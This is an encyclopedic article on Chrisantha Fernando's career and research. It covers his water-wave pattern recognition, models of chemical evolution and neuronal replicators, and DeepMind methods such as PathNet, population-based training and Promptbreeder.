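# Chrisantha Fernando: career and main works

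## Career, collaborators and present role

Chrisantha Fernando is a researcher in artificial intelligence and theoretical biology. He trained as a doctor, wrote a thesis on the origin of life, and lectured at Queen Mary University of London before moving to DeepMind, the Google-owned London laboratory now called Google DeepMind. *Copying and Evolution of Neuronal Topology* (Fernando, Karishma and Szathmáry, 2008) states a premise shared by most of his work, that natural selection is an algorithm for generating adaptation and that an algorithm can have many implementations. Genes are one implementation, and Fernando has spent his career looking for others or trying to build them.

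Much of the current interest in him comes from Promptbreeder (2023), a program in which a language model rewrites the instructions that people would normally write for it, keeps the versions that score well, and revises how it rewrites them. Researchers who want AI systems to improve themselves treat it as an early working example. Tim Rocktäschel, a co-author, listed self-improving loops for writing prompts among the field's practical results in *Open-Endedness, World Models, and the Automation of Innovation*, a keynote at the 2025 ICLR machine-learning conference.

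### Oxford, Sussex and the doctorate

Fernando first studied medicine at Oxford. According to an undated speaker biography from the festival HowTheLightGetsIn, he then took a master's degree in Evolutionary and Adaptive Systems at the University of Sussex, followed by a PhD simulating the origin of life with the Hungarian biologist Eörs Szathmáry. The QMUL Game AI Group at Queen Mary, which hosted him for a talk in March 2018, wrote in its announcement, *Combining Evolution and Learning* (2018), that he "started his career as a medical doctor". Neither source includes the dates of his medical training or the place where he practised.

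The master's course at Sussex put him among people who used evolution as an engineering tool. In the early 1990s Dave Cliff, Inman Harvey and Phil Husbands had made the university one of the first centres of evolutionary robotics, in which researchers breed a robot's controller instead of designing it. They encode a small neural network as a string of digits, let the network drive a robot for a short trial, and score the result. They then copy the high-scoring strings with slight changes and repeat the cycle over many generations. In the group's best-known experiment, a camera hung from a gantry and moved over a small arena as if on wheels. It had to approach a white triangle and ignore a white rectangle. The string determined the network's wiring and which patches of the camera image it received. One successful controller used only two patches, because their positions were enough to detect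 the triangle's sloping edge.

Fernando trained in this setting, but his known work from Sussex is mostly on other subjects. With Sampsa Sojakka, his collaborator there in the early 2000s, he used a container of water as part of a computer. The University of Sussex's page *Chrisantha Fernando* lists selected publications from 2012 to 2019. Only one is close to robotics, a 2012 article with Nathaniel Virgo, Bill Bigge and Husbands on physical objects that replicate and can evolve. These objects are machines in a loose sense, but far from robots that steer themselves. Because the list starts in 2012, it can't rule out an earlier paper on robots from his time as a student.

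Fernando later worked on robots at Queen Mary. In July 2013 he and Alexander Churchill were leading EROS (Evolutionary Robot Operating System), which ran on 3D-printed robots and on the Nao, a small commercial humanoid. For the first experiment on their project page, *sub project darwinian neurodynamics* (2013), they put the Nao in a Jolly Jumper, a bouncing harness made for babies, and evolved the parameters of its movements. They scored each attempt by adding up the changes in the robot's accelerometer readings, so jerky, vigorous movement scored well. The page is a notebook entry about work in progress, so it is better evidence of what Fernando was trying than of what he had achieved.

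Fernando's doctorate was also from Sussex, according to the library record for the thesis, *The evolution of the chemoton* (2005). The chemoton is the chemist Tibor Gánti's model of a minimal living system. The record doesn't include a supervisor, so the only evidence of Szathmáry's involvement is the festival's word "with", which could mean supervision or a looser collaboration. Szathmáry was already well known for *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995), which he wrote with John Maynard Smith, and he became Fernando's longest-standing collaborator. They were still publishing together in 2019, on information copying in hippocampal circuits.

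There is less evidence for the years just after the thesis. The 2008 paper on neuronal copying lists three authors and four affiliations: the MRC National Institute for Medical Research at Mill Hill in London, Collegium Budapest, the Parmenides Foundation in Munich, and Eötvös University in Budapest. Its database record does not show which author held which affiliation. But journals usually number affiliations in the order of the authors, and Fernando is the first author and Mill Hill the first address. Szathmáry was using Eötvös and a Parmenides centre as his addresses by 2012. Fernando therefore very likely held a post at the Mill Hill institute around 2008. Collegium Budapest may have been a second base for him, but it could equally have been Szathmáry's.

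### Queen Mary and the move to DeepMind

By April 2012 Fernando was at Queen Mary. *Selectionist and evolutionary approaches to brain function* (2012), which he wrote with Szathmáry and Husbands, lists him in both Queen Mary's School of Electronic Engineering and Computer Science and the Department of Informatics at Sussex. It gives a Queen Mary postal address but still a Sussex e-mail address. The QMUL Game AI Group describes him as a lecturer but gives no starting date. His regular co-authors by then included Husbands and Vera Vasas, who both worked with him and Simon McGregor on a 2012 article about chemical networks that evolve the ability to learn associations.

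Fernando spent much of his time at Queen Mary on INSIGHT, a European Union project coordinated by Szathmáry. It studied Darwinian neurodynamics, the proposal that the brain copies, varies and selects patterns or circuits while it thinks and learns. *Models of Neuronal Replicators*, an INSIGHT report from March 2014, describes Fernando's model as the most complete the partners had. The model had appeared in the journal *Cognitive Science* three months earlier. The Sussex partners, including Husbands, were still simulating networks of spiking neurons, after a delay in signing the grant agreement had set them back six months. Szathmáry's team at Parmenides was adapting an existing self-organising network for the same purpose.

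Nobody seems to have announced when Fernando moved to DeepMind, but the addresses on his papers narrow it down. *A Denoising Autoencoder that Guides Stochastic Search* (Churchill, Sigtia and Fernando, April 2014) gives Queen Mary addresses, including e-mail, for all three authors. Their sequel, *Learning to Generate Genotypes with Neural Networks* (April 2016), keeps Fernando's Queen Mary affiliation but gives him a Google e-mail address. *Convolution by Evolution* (Fernando, Banarse and colleagues, June 2016) lists Google DeepMind as the only affiliation. He therefore moved between spring 2014 and June 2016. If the e-mail address is a fair guide, he had arrived by April 2016, and the Queen Mary affiliation on that month's paper probably reflects where the work began. CORDIS, the EU's database of research projects, marks Queen Mary's participation in INSIGHT as ended, which would fit Fernando's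 departure, but the entry gives neither a date nor a reason.

Fernando's collaborators changed when he changed jobs. Dylan Banarse, the second author of *Convolution by Evolution*, worked with him repeatedly at DeepMind, including on Promptbreeder and PathNet, a method for evolving routes through a large neural network. Simon Osindero, who had written an influential 2006 paper with Geoffrey Hinton and Yee-Whye Teh on training deep networks, worked with Fernando on computer-generated art and Promptbreeder. Piotr Mirowski, who also worked on the art projects, describes himself in his AMiner profile as a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind whose interests range from navigation and weather forecasting to computational creativity. Rocktäschel led DeepMind's open-endedness team but has since left. His London Tech Week speaker profile, *Tim Rocktaschel*, lists his DeepMind posts as past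 and his professorship at University College London as current.

Fernando's own present role is less clear. His last dated job title, senior research scientist at Google DeepMind, comes from Queen Mary's notice of March 2018. The HowTheLightGetsIn biography describes him as "currently at DeepMind" but gives no job title or date, so it does not establish whether he still works there in late 2026.

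### Units, fitness and a very small genetic algorithm

Fernando's basic vocabulary comes from evolutionary biology, particularly from Maynard Smith. A unit of evolution is anything that multiplies, passes on its traits and varies, so that natural selection can act on it. In 2008 Fernando and colleagues used the closely related term "unit of selection". Their examples included organisms, lymphocytes (immune cells whose lineages compete inside a body), computer programs and strings of binary digits. Because the definition doesn't specify a material, Fernando can also apply it to chemicals and neurons.

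Fitness is the score that decides which candidates in a population leave copies. In nature nobody assigns this score, and an organism's fitness shows in the offspring it leaves. In a computer the experimenter has to define it, and selection favours whatever scores well, whether or not that is what the experimenter intended. A Nao robot in a harness, scored on summed accelerometer changes, does well by thrashing about because the score does not reward graceful movement.

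The simplest way to put these pieces together is a tournament genetic algorithm, which compares a few candidates and overwrites a loser with a mutated copy of a winner. Inman Harvey of Sussex published a particularly bare version, the microbial genetic algorithm. Suppose each candidate is a string of eight binary digits and fitness is the number of ones. The program picks two at random:

- Candidate A is 11011010, with a fitness of 5.
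- Candidate B is 01000110, with a fitness of 3.

A wins and stays unchanged. The program copies A over B, so both are now 11011010, and then flips one randomly chosen digit of the copy. If it flips the third digit, the new B is 11111010 and has a fitness of 6. The program then picks another pair from the population and repeats the process.

In Harvey's full version, each of the loser's digits takes the winner's value with a fixed probability, often a half, and otherwise stays the same. Harvey compared this to bacteria, which can pass genes to a neighbour without reproducing, and named the procedure after them. It takes only a few lines of code.

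The copying step protects what the population already has. Five of the eight digits in A are ones, so a random flip makes the copy worse five times out of eight. But A keeps its score of 5, and the next contest can start from it. Fernando and colleagues made the same point about brains, that a bad change may destroy a good solution if a circuit can only alter itself, whereas replication leaves the original intact.

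In this example, the chance that a random flip helps falls from three in eight at a fitness of 5 to one in eight at a fitness of 7. On harder problems, where several digits must change together before the score rises, blind mutation can stall. Churchill and colleagues took up this problem in 2014 with a system that learned how to mutate its strings. They kept a slowly fading memory of the best strings so far, and in each generation they trained a small neural network to restore those strings from corrupted versions. The network had to pass the information through a narrow middle layer, which forced it to pick up regularities, such as digits that tend to go together. Its outputs were probabilities, which the program sampled to produce offspring.

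The method beat a standard genetic algorithm on several test problems, including the knapsack problem (choosing the most valuable items that fit under a weight limit) and MAXSAT (satisfying as many logical conditions as possible). In the 2016 follow-up paper, Churchill and colleagues tried a second kind of network alongside the first and reported that the approach regularly did better than other evolutionary techniques.

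Biologists call a system's capacity to produce useful variants evolvability, and it can itself evolve. Fernando was interested in this well before he worked with language models. In the 2008 paper, he and his co-authors noted a growing view among evolutionary theorists that natural selection can act on itself and become a better search method. They added that this requires a unit that encodes the mechanism of its own copying. Not every unit can do that, and they suspected that neurons might be especially well suited to it.

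### Gradient descent and open-ended evolution

Most neural networks today learn by gradient descent instead, which makes many small changes to a network's weights, the adjustable numbers inside it, each of which reduces the error. If a network has a single weight w and its error is (w − 3)², then at w = 1 the error is 4 and its slope is −4, so raising w will lower the error. The algorithm subtracts a small fraction of the slope from w. If that fraction is a tenth, w rises to 1.4 and the error falls to 2.56. The next step takes w to 1.72 and the error to about 1.64. In a large network, the algorithm adjusts billions of weights at once in this way.

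Gradient descent wastes far fewer attempts than evolution's blind mutation because it follows a slope. But an all-or-nothing choice, such as whether to connect two parts of a network, has no slope in any simple sense. Evolution can handle such choices because it needs only a score. Fernando and colleagues combined the two methods in *Convolution by Evolution*, using evolution to choose the network's structure and gradient descent to set its weights. They called their algorithm Lamarckian, after the old theory that parents pass on what they acquire in life, because offspring inherited what their parents had learned.

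Both methods, as described so far, eventually stop. In the eight-digit example, the population stops improving once it reaches 11111111, and in the one-weight network, w settles at 3. Open-ended evolution keeps producing new and more complex forms. Life on Earth is the standard example, and no one has a fully convincing artificial one. AI researchers have broadened the idea to cover processes other than evolution. In his 2025 keynote, Rocktäschel described open-endedness as the study of systems that generate "endless sequences of novel but learnable artifacts". The word "learnable" excludes random noise, which is always new in a trivial way but which nobody would call creative.

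Fernando began his research career working on open-ended evolution. For his doctorate, he modelled how a chemoton could evolve. Gánti had proposed the chemoton as the minimal system capable of open-ended evolution. It consists of a metabolism, a membrane and a replicating template, which each make more of themselves and depend on one another chemically.

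## Early research on water, chemistry and the brain

### Computing with waves

In 2003, two years before he finished his thesis on the chemoton, Fernando published *Pattern Recognition in a Bucket* with Sojakka. The paper was a response to the liquid state machine, a neural network design that the computer scientist Wolfgang Maass and colleagues had published in 2002. The "liquid" in Maass's design is a large network of simulated neurons with fixed connections. An input sends activity through the network much as a stone sends ripples across a pond, and the activity briefly retains a trace of the input. Training adjusts only a simple classifier that reads the network's state. Fernando and Sojakka replaced the simulated neurons with a tank of water.

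They fixed LEGO motors to a transparent tank, shone a light through the water onto cardboard and filmed the result. According to Maksymov's *Analogue and Physical Reservoir Computing Using Water Waves* (2023), the motors could make waves at eight places, and the camera took five frames a second at 320 by 240 pixels. A program filtered each frame and passed the numbers to a perceptron, one of the simplest classifiers, which multiplies each input by a weight, adds up the results and outputs yes if the total is above a threshold.

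The first task was XOR, in which the correct output is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A perceptron can't solve this alone. It outputs 1 when w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ is greater than a threshold t, and 0 otherwise. It must output 0 when both inputs are 0, so t can't be negative. It must output 1 when only one input is 1, so w₁ and w₂ must each be greater than t. Since t isn't negative, their sum is also greater than t, and the perceptron wrongly outputs 1 when both inputs are 1.

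Water gets around this because waves interfere. Where ripples from two motors meet, they reinforce each other at some points and cancel at others, so the picture with both motors running differs from the two single-motor pictures laid on top of each other. If a patch of the image, x₃, lights up only when both motors run, then x₁ + x₂ − 2x₃ is 1 when one motor is on and 0 otherwise, and a threshold of a half solves the problem. The real tank gave the perceptron about 700 extra numbers. Fernando and Sojakka compared this to using "a machete to garnish canapes" and admitted that it was excessive for XOR.

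For their second task, speech recognition, they recorded one person saying "zero" and "one" twenty times each, split the sounds into their component frequencies and used these to drive the motors. Ripples take time to die away, so a single frame contains traces of slightly earlier sounds, and the water turns a pattern in time into a pattern in space. Heil (2021), in a blog post about the experiment, puts the perceptron's error rate at about 1% with the water and 25% without it.

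Those errors were measured on the same recordings used to train the perceptron. With hundreds of inputs and only forty recordings, it could have done well partly by memorising them. The result is good evidence that the waves made the two words easier to separate, but weak evidence that the tank would recognise a new speaker. Maksymov points out a more reassuring finding, that the water did not become chaotic when all the motors ran. If it had, two nearly identical recordings would soon have produced unrelated ripples, leaving the perceptron no stable pattern to learn.

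Researchers have since built such devices, now called physical reservoir computers, from electronic, optical, magnetic and mechanical parts. They have also simulated one that uses 125 oscillating bubbles to forecast chaotic data.

The water computer is loosely related to Fernando's later work through the idea that a computation can run in any material with the right dynamics. It is not an example of natural selection, because nothing in the tank multiplies or inherits anything. Fernando soon applied the idea about computation to biology, asking with Ben Jones, Dov Stekel and Jonathan Rowe whether the gene network of the bacterium *E. coli* could serve as a liquid state machine.

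### When chemistry begins to evolve

Fernando and Rowe also worked on the more basic question of when a mixture of chemicals becomes able to evolve by natural selection. Modern cells pass on their traits by copying DNA, but the copying requires enzymes that the DNA itself encodes, so something simpler must have come first. Gánti's chemoton has no enzymes but still has a template, a chain molecule that acts as a pattern for its own copy. In *Natural selection in chemical evolution* (2007), Fernando and Rowe tried to do without the template as well.

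Their candidate for the first unit of evolution was a liposome, a microscopic bubble with a fatty membrane. In their simulation, liposomes take in food molecules from outside, grow, and split when something shakes them. The molecules inside react according to an artificial chemistry that conserves mass and energy. Very rarely, a reaction produces a new kind of molecule, which reacts with the others and starts a chain of reactions that creates many more new substances.

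Most novelties of this kind disappear. If a liposome shares its contents equally each time it splits, ten divisions leave each descendant with less than a thousandth of the original amount. The exception is an autocatalyst, a molecule that helps to make more of itself. If its amount doubles between divisions, every descendant gets as much as the parent had, so the liposome passes on a trait without genes.

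Fernando and Rowe used a simple program to try such accidents one after another and keep those that improved the liposome's growth. Rare autocatalysts that helped growth became permanent and gradually formed a shared core of metabolism. Sometimes a liposome benefited from losing an autocatalyst that competed with the useful ones. Fernando and Rowe concluded that self-organisation, which the theorist Stuart Kauffman and others had proposed as the source of order in early chemistry, could not produce that order without selection.

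Evolution was easier in the program than it would be in nature, because the program never lost its best liposome. Fernando and Rowe therefore also simulated a finite population without that protection, to find out what a laboratory version would have to achieve. Heredity was also limited, because a liposome can pass on only the autocatalysts that its chemistry allows, whereas a DNA strand can carry practically any sequence.

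Kauffman joined Vasas, Fernando, Mauro Santos and Szathmáry for a follow-up, *Evolution before genes* (2012). They could not confirm earlier claims that self-sustaining sets of molecules evolve in any interesting way by themselves. Adaptations did accumulate when the chemistry contained many separate autocatalytic cores, which liposomes could gain through rare reactions and lose when they divided. This condition is fairly demanding, and experiments are needed to test whether early chemistry on Earth met it.

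### The neuronal replicator hypothesis

A brain has no obvious counterpart to a dividing liposome, but in the 1980s the neuroscientist Gerald Edelman proposed a theory of the brain that he called neural Darwinism. He proposed that development produces many varied groups of neurons, which then compete, so that experience strengthens the useful groups at the expense of the rest. Jean-Pierre Changeux had put forward a similar theory about connections between neurons. Francis Crick, the co-discoverer of the structure of DNA, objected in 1989 that Edelman's theory did not describe natural selection as Maynard Smith had defined it, because the groups do not copy themselves.

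The objection is about more than the name, because, as *Breeding novel solutions in the brain* points out, Edelman's process amounts to one round of variation and selection, even if that round lasts for years. Evolution is powerful because it repeats the process, starting each round with copies of the variants selected in the last. Experiments have confirmed that selection among neurons and connections takes place during development, but they have not settled whether copying also occurs.

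The neurobiologist William Calvin had suggested how one patch of cortex could copy the firing patterns of neurons in another, but not how it could copy the connections between those neurons. This was like explaining how each letter of DNA pairs with a new letter, but not how the new letters join into a strand. In 2008, Fernando and colleagues tried to explain how the connections could be copied. They called their proposal the neuronal replicator hypothesis, and it became the starting point for Darwinian neurodynamics.

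The 2008 model has two layers of simulated neurons, a parent layer and an offspring layer. Each parent neuron connects strongly to one counterpart in the offspring layer, so neuron A drives neuron A′ and B drives B′. Neuroscientists call this a topographic map, and the brain has many of them. When Fernando and colleagues let the map form by itself, it sometimes came out shifted or connected two parent neurons to the same counterpart. For the copying experiments, they assumed a perfect map.

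Connections within the offspring layer start out weak and random. Outside stimulation makes parent neurons fire at random, about five times a second. If A has a strong connection to B, B tends to fire just after A, and through the map B′ tends to fire just after A′. Connections in the offspring layer then change through spike-timing-dependent plasticity, a rule that neuroscientists have observed in real synapses. It strengthens a connection when the sending neuron fires shortly before the receiving one and weakens it when the order is reversed. The connection from A′ to B′ therefore strengthens. The offspring layer reconstructs the parent's wiring only from the timing of the spikes, which Fernando and colleagues noted is a form of causal inference.

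In the most successful test, the offspring layer copied a chain of 50 neurons without error in 1,000 simulated seconds. But this chain was easy to copy because no neuron had a strong connection to more than one other, so the layer only had to copy a row of separate pairs.

Circuits of three neurons were much harder. The timing rule copied only 2 of 15 such circuits correctly, and its mistakes were systematic:

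- If A drives B and B drives C, A also fires before C, and the copy gains a direct connection from A to C.
- If A drives both B and C but reaches B sooner, the copy gains a false connection from B to C.
- If A and B drive each other, the rule weakens each connection more than it strengthens it, and the copy loses both.
- If A drives C directly and also through B, the direct signal arrives first. C has already fired by the time B does, so the copy tends to lose the connection from B to C.

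All four come from the difficulty of telling causes from correlations. Stimulating the parent less often, about once a second, produced fewer accidental correlations and raised the score to 8 out of 15.

Fernando and colleagues then added error correction. One kind of "observer" neuron responds when a neuron in the copy fires although its parent has not fired in the past 10 milliseconds, and weakens the inputs responsible. A second kind responds when the parent fires and the copy does not, and strengthens the copy's inputs. At the original rate of stimulation, the two together raised the score from 2 to 7, with another 5 circuits partly right. But at the lower rate the second kind made copying worse, and the researchers conceded that the scheme had many adjustable settings.

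Larger circuits needed another mechanism because activity that spreads widely through the parent layer produces correlations between neurons that have no direct connection. In the final version of the model, a neuron that fires mainly because of its neighbours still signals to its counterpart in the other layer, but an inhibitory neuron stops it from passing the spike to others in its own layer. Activity then spreads only one step within the layer, which removes most of the misleading correlations.

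This version copied well enough to support evolution. The simulation copied a circuit, added one random connection, compared the two layers and erased the worse one. It then copied the survivor back the other way. A circuit of six neurons came very close to a target wiring within 300 generations, and one of ten neurons, with 90 possible connections, also succeeded. Fitness was closeness to a wiring diagram that the researchers had chosen in advance, so the runs don't show whether a brain could solve a real problem this way. The process may also be too slow to explain thinking. If every generation took 1,000 seconds, 300 of them would take about three and a half days.

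The model does not achieve the evolvability hoped for in the paper, in which selection among neurons might act "self-referentially to improve itself". Its circuits evolve, but the copying mechanism stays fixed and the program imposes the mutations from outside.

### Evidence and later models

Fernando and colleagues set out to explore what copying would require, and did not claim to have confirmed that it happens. They said such replicators might not exist, in which case the model would still be a useful theoretical exercise.

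Several of the model's assumptions are debatable. It assumes that one spike is enough to make the next neuron fire. But the paper cites measurements by the neuroscientist Moshe Abeles in which one cortical neuron's spike typically raised the chance of another firing by about 0.3%, and by 20% at most. Fernando and colleagues replied that neurons under heavy bombardment, as in some phases of deep sleep, can respond to single spikes. They also cited nearly one-to-one wiring in the cerebellum as support for the map. They had some evidence for circuits like their first kind of observer neuron, but less for the second.

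Fernando's next proposal, *Evolvable neuronal paths* (2011), written with Vasas, Szathmáry and Husbands, treats a path of neurons through a network as the unit of evolution, so circuits don't have to be copied from one place to another. Each path produces some behaviour. Activity takes one path or another partly by chance, and reward strengthens the paths that work. Paths vary by growing side branches to new neurons, and can also cross over, so that part of one joins part of another. Because paths often share neurons, a change to one may disturb others. Networks with loops were a particular problem because activity in a loop has no clear beginning or end. Fernando later reused evolved paths for machine learning in PathNet.

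His 2012 review with Szathmáry and Husbands critically appraised the theories of the brain that people had called Darwinian. They agreed with Crick that most of these theories, including Edelman's and Changeux's, involve selection but no replicators. Calvin's was one of two exceptions. They also argued that replicators would be useful in a brain when good solutions are rare in a very large space of possibilities, because copying moves the search effort to wherever something has already worked. This argument is not evidence that brains do copy, and they accepted that finding real neuronal replicators remained a challenge.

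Three years later, De Vladar and Szathmáry (2015) wrote in *Neuronal boost to evolutionary dynamics* that the hypothesis still had no experimental verification, which they attributed to its being very recent. They treated copying as a black box and simulated what would follow if it worked. Circuits of 20 neurons learned by strengthening connections between neurons that fired together, while better circuits overwrote worse ones. Selection without learning stalled short of the best solution, but circuits that also learned reached it. They reached it orders of magnitude faster when the researchers started again with the connections already learned, because those connections steered new variation toward changes that tended to help. This is the evolvability hoped for in the 2008 paper, but it depends on a copying process that the model assumes.

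The observations that fit the hypothesis also fit other explanations. Brains add and remove synapses throughout life, which could supply variation, but learning also needs these changes. Some memories depend on the hippocampus at first and on the neocortex later, and one memory for eye movements starts in the cerebellar cortex and moves to a group of cells deeper in the brain. Fernando and colleagues suggested in 2008 that circuit copying might explain such transfers, and proposed looking for it around the hippocampus. He and Szathmáry returned to that region in their 2019 paper on information copying. But *Novelty and imitation within the brain*, a 2021 paper by Czégel, Giaffar and colleagues, including Szathmáry, still described the neural basis of replication, selection and heritable variation as unknown.

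Copying looks considerably easier in their own model, which uses reservoir computing, the principle behind the water tank, with simulated neurons in place of water. Each reservoir is a network with fixed internal connections and a trainable output, and the firing pattern at that output is the unit of evolution. When two neighbouring reservoirs compete, the one with the fitter pattern becomes the teacher, and the other adjusts its output until it produces nearly the same pattern. The two networks can be wired completely differently, so the model does not need the neuron-by-neuron map of 2008. Mutations come from imperfect teaching and random noise.

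Czégel and colleagues tried this on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest round trip through a list of cities) and on artificial problems with many misleading partial solutions. The population of patterns kept the good solutions it had found and continued to improve as long as noise stayed below a sharp limit. Above it, mutations destroyed good patterns faster than selection could preserve them, as also happens in the evolution of genes.

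If copying requires only that one network learn to imitate another, a single instance of it in a brain would be weak evidence that patterns evolve there. An experiment would have to follow a pattern through several rounds of copying and show that variations are copied too and that better versions replace worse ones. Czégel and colleagues drew family trees of this kind for their simulated firing patterns, using a complete record of which reservoir had taught which.

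## Evolution and neural networks at DeepMind

### PathNet

At DeepMind, Fernando turned the evolved paths of his 2011 brain model into a method for training artificial neural networks. He wanted a network to reuse what it had learned on one task without losing it. Suppose a network can tell handwritten fives from sixes, and an engineer wants it to learn another pair of digits. The engineer can fine-tune the network by continuing to train its existing weights, which may save time if the tasks have something in common. But gradient descent then changes the weights the network used for fives and sixes, and the network often loses its ability to tell them apart, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

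One way to keep a neural network from forgetting an old task when it learns a new one is to freeze the first network and train a second one beside it. A DeepMind team did this in 2016 with progressive neural networks, in which the second network also receives signals from the frozen one through connections that the designers choose in advance. In *PathNet*, Fernando, Banarse and colleagues (2017) used evolution to decide which parts of the old network a new task should use. They imagined many users training one giant network on different tasks, but their experiments covered at most two tasks in a row.

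A PathNet has several layers, each containing modules, which are small neural networks. A path lists the modules to use in each layer, usually no more than three or four per layer. The program adds up the outputs of the chosen modules in one layer and passes the sum to the chosen modules in the next. Each task has its own output layer.

For the digit tasks, the network had three layers of ten modules, and a path could use up to three modules per layer. A path was therefore a 3 by 3 matrix of numbers from 1 to 10. One possible path is 2, 5, 9 in the first layer, 1, 4, 7 in the second and 3, 6, 10 in the third. If every path uses three different modules per layer, there are 120³, or about 1.7 million, to choose from. The search worked as follows:

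1. The program creates 64 random paths and picks two of them.
2. It trains each of the two on 50 batches of 16 images, and gradient descent changes only the weights on the path in use. The path's fitness is the share of images it classifies correctly during this training.
3. It overwrites the losing path with a copy of the winner. It then selects each of the copy's nine entries with probability 1/9 and adds a random whole number from −2 to 2 to any that it selects.
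4. It repeats these contests until the network has learned the task. It then freezes the modules on the best path, resets all the other weights to random values and starts the second task with 64 new paths.

Each of the nine entries has a 1/9 probability of being selected, so each copy has one selected entry on average. About 35% of copies, or (8/9)⁹, have no selected entries. In the path above, a mutation might add 2 to the 4 in the second layer, so that the copy uses module 6 instead of module 4.

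The contests copy only the module numbers. The weights stay in the modules, where any path can use them, so the training of a losing path isn't necessarily wasted. During the second task, new paths can run through the frozen modules, but gradient descent can't change those modules' weights, so the network keeps the first skill. However, every finished task leaves fewer free modules for the next.

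Fernando and colleagues wrote that the idea behind PathNet was "first conceived of within the framework of Darwinian Neurodynamics". In the 2011 model, evolution set both the route of a path and the strengths of its connections, and the model did about as well as an ordinary genetic algorithm. In PathNet, gradient descent sets the weights and evolution decides only which of them to train. The researchers also proposed that the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain, similarly control which parts of the cortex are active and able to learn, but they did not test this.

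### How well PathNet worked

The researchers made the digit tasks harder by adding heavy noise to the images. PathNet needed an average of 167 generations to learn two tasks in sequence. A network with a single fixed path of the maximum size needed 195 when it learned both from scratch, and 229 when it learned the second by fine-tuning. The weights from the first task evidently slowed learning of the second during fine-tuning.

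These totals include the first task, so part of PathNet's lead may come from learning that task faster, before there was anything to reuse. The speedup also didn't depend on how many modules the second task shared with the first. Fernando and colleagues thought this was because PathNet shared modules only when sharing was useful, but the result would also make sense if sharing contributed little. When the unused weights weren't reset, PathNet did no better than fine-tuning.

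A test on small photographs and pictures of house numbers is better evidence of transfer, because it compares PathNet's accuracy on the same task when learned first and when learned second. After 500 generations, PathNet classified 25.5% of the house numbers correctly when it learned them first and 35.7% when it learned them second. For the photographs, accuracy rose from 35.3% to 39.8%. These accuracies are all low, and Fernando and his co-authors acknowledged that this kind of network was too small to do well on such images.

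For video games, they ran 64 copies of the learning program in parallel, each with its own path. Typically, a copy played ten games and then compared its score with those of 20 others. If any had done at least as well, it switched to a mutated version of the best one's path. The frozen path from the first game stayed active during the second. The researchers used three Atari games as first tasks and twelve as second tasks, and also tested three games from Labyrinth, a first-person 3D environment. They divided the average score during training by that of a fixed-path network that learned the second game from scratch, so a value above 1 means faster learning.

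| Games | Fine-tuning | PathNet |
|---|---|---|
| Atari, all 36 pairs | 1.16 | 1.33 |
| Atari, without River Raid to Robotank | 1.05 | 1.17 |
| Labyrinth, all 6 pairs | 1.00 | 1.26 |
| Labyrinth, without its best pair | 0.98 | 0.93 |

PathNet's Labyrinth average depends on one pair of games, which has a value of 2.95. In the first game the player collects apples and avoids lemons, and in the second it can accept a lemon to reach a more valuable melon. Without this pair, PathNet was slower than learning from scratch and slightly behind fine-tuning. The Atari result is more robust, since PathNet beat fine-tuning in 23 of the 36 pairs and stays ahead when the largest value is left out. But it did badly on Star Gunner, with values between 0.25 and 0.50.

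All the figures in the table come from the best run in a search over training settings. On Atari, the researchers tried 243 settings for PathNet and 45 for the controls. The best of 243 attempts will usually beat the best of 45 even if the methods are equally good, so the gap between 1.33 and 1.16 probably overstates PathNet's advantage. The comparison on the apples-and-lemons game was fairer, because the researchers tried the same 243 settings for every method and averaged over all of them. PathNet did better both on first learning the game and on learning it again. This suggests that it was less sensitive to its settings, though the evidence comes from only one game.

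*Gated Target Propagation for Compositional Generalization in Continual Learning* (2026) groups PathNet with other methods that protect old skills by changing the network's architecture. Its successors include RPS-Net (2020), which searches for a path for each task and favours paths that earlier tasks have used, and MNTDP (2021), which assembles a network for each task from reusable modules. The 2026 paper also cautions that a network that reuses modules on a new task has not necessarily learned to combine its skills in new ways. Fernando's giant shared network would probably need that ability.

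Other researchers kept the modules but replaced evolution with other ways of choosing them. Routing Networks, which *NeuronSoup* (2026) compares with PathNet, use reinforcement learning (training by reward) to choose modules for each input. Fernando and his co-authors had suggested a similar change. The most widely used modular design is the mixture of experts, which many large language models use. In this design, a small router, trained together with the rest of the network, sends each word or part of a word to a few modules. A Google team published an influential version in the same month as PathNet, and *Continual Reinforcement Learning Is an Integration Problem* (2026) cites both papers.

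### Evolving structure, settings and starting weights

Seven months before PathNet, in *Convolution by Evolution*, Fernando and colleagues applied their Lamarckian mix of evolution and gradient descent to a small network that generates the weights of a large one. The small network takes the positions of two neurons in the large network and outputs the weight of the connection between them. Gradient descent trains the small network by passing the large network's errors back to it.

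The large network had to restore handwritten digits after the researchers had blanked out a tenth of the pixels. It had 157,684 weights and biases, which the small network could generate from about 200 numbers. In the generated network, each neuron in the middle layer applied nearly the same blob-shaped filter, centred on a different place in the image. This is approximately convolution, which engineers normally build into image-recognition networks by hand. The compression reduced accuracy somewhat. One version with 191 parameters had an error of 0.096, against 0.076 for a full-sized network trained directly. On characters from other alphabets, both had an error of 0.121.

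Gradient descent also has settings, called hyperparameters, such as the size of its steps. Researchers usually fix these before training, often after many trial runs. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, adjusted them during training instead. Their method trains a population of networks in parallel, each with different settings. At intervals, it replaces the weights and settings of a poorly performing network with those of a better one, then changes the copied settings slightly, for instance by multiplying each by 0.8 or 1.2.

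On 15 levels of the 3D environment DeepMind Lab, the best network in a population of 40 reached an average of 106% of human performance, compared with 93% for the best of 40 networks with randomly chosen, fixed settings. On four Atari games, the corresponding figures were 181% and 147%. Both groups had the same number of networks and training steps, so this is a fairer comparison than PathNet's on Atari. Fernando was the eleventh of twelve authors, so it is hard to tell how much he contributed.

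Population-based training became popular for reinforcement learning, and DeepMind used it in 2019 for systems that reached human level in a version of Quake III and grandmaster level in StarCraft II. Its main weakness is that it favours quick gains. Smaller training steps often improve a network's score immediately, so they are selected, and the whole population may settle on a mediocre solution. In *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025), Doulazmi, Lehuger and colleagues showed that the method could do worse than random search over long runs, and improved it by dividing the population into groups that run selection at different intervals.

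Researchers have also asked whether the method justifies the computation needed to train so many networks. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) reports that reusing a sequence of settings found by a population to train a single image classifier can give similar results, but that this works less well in reinforcement learning.

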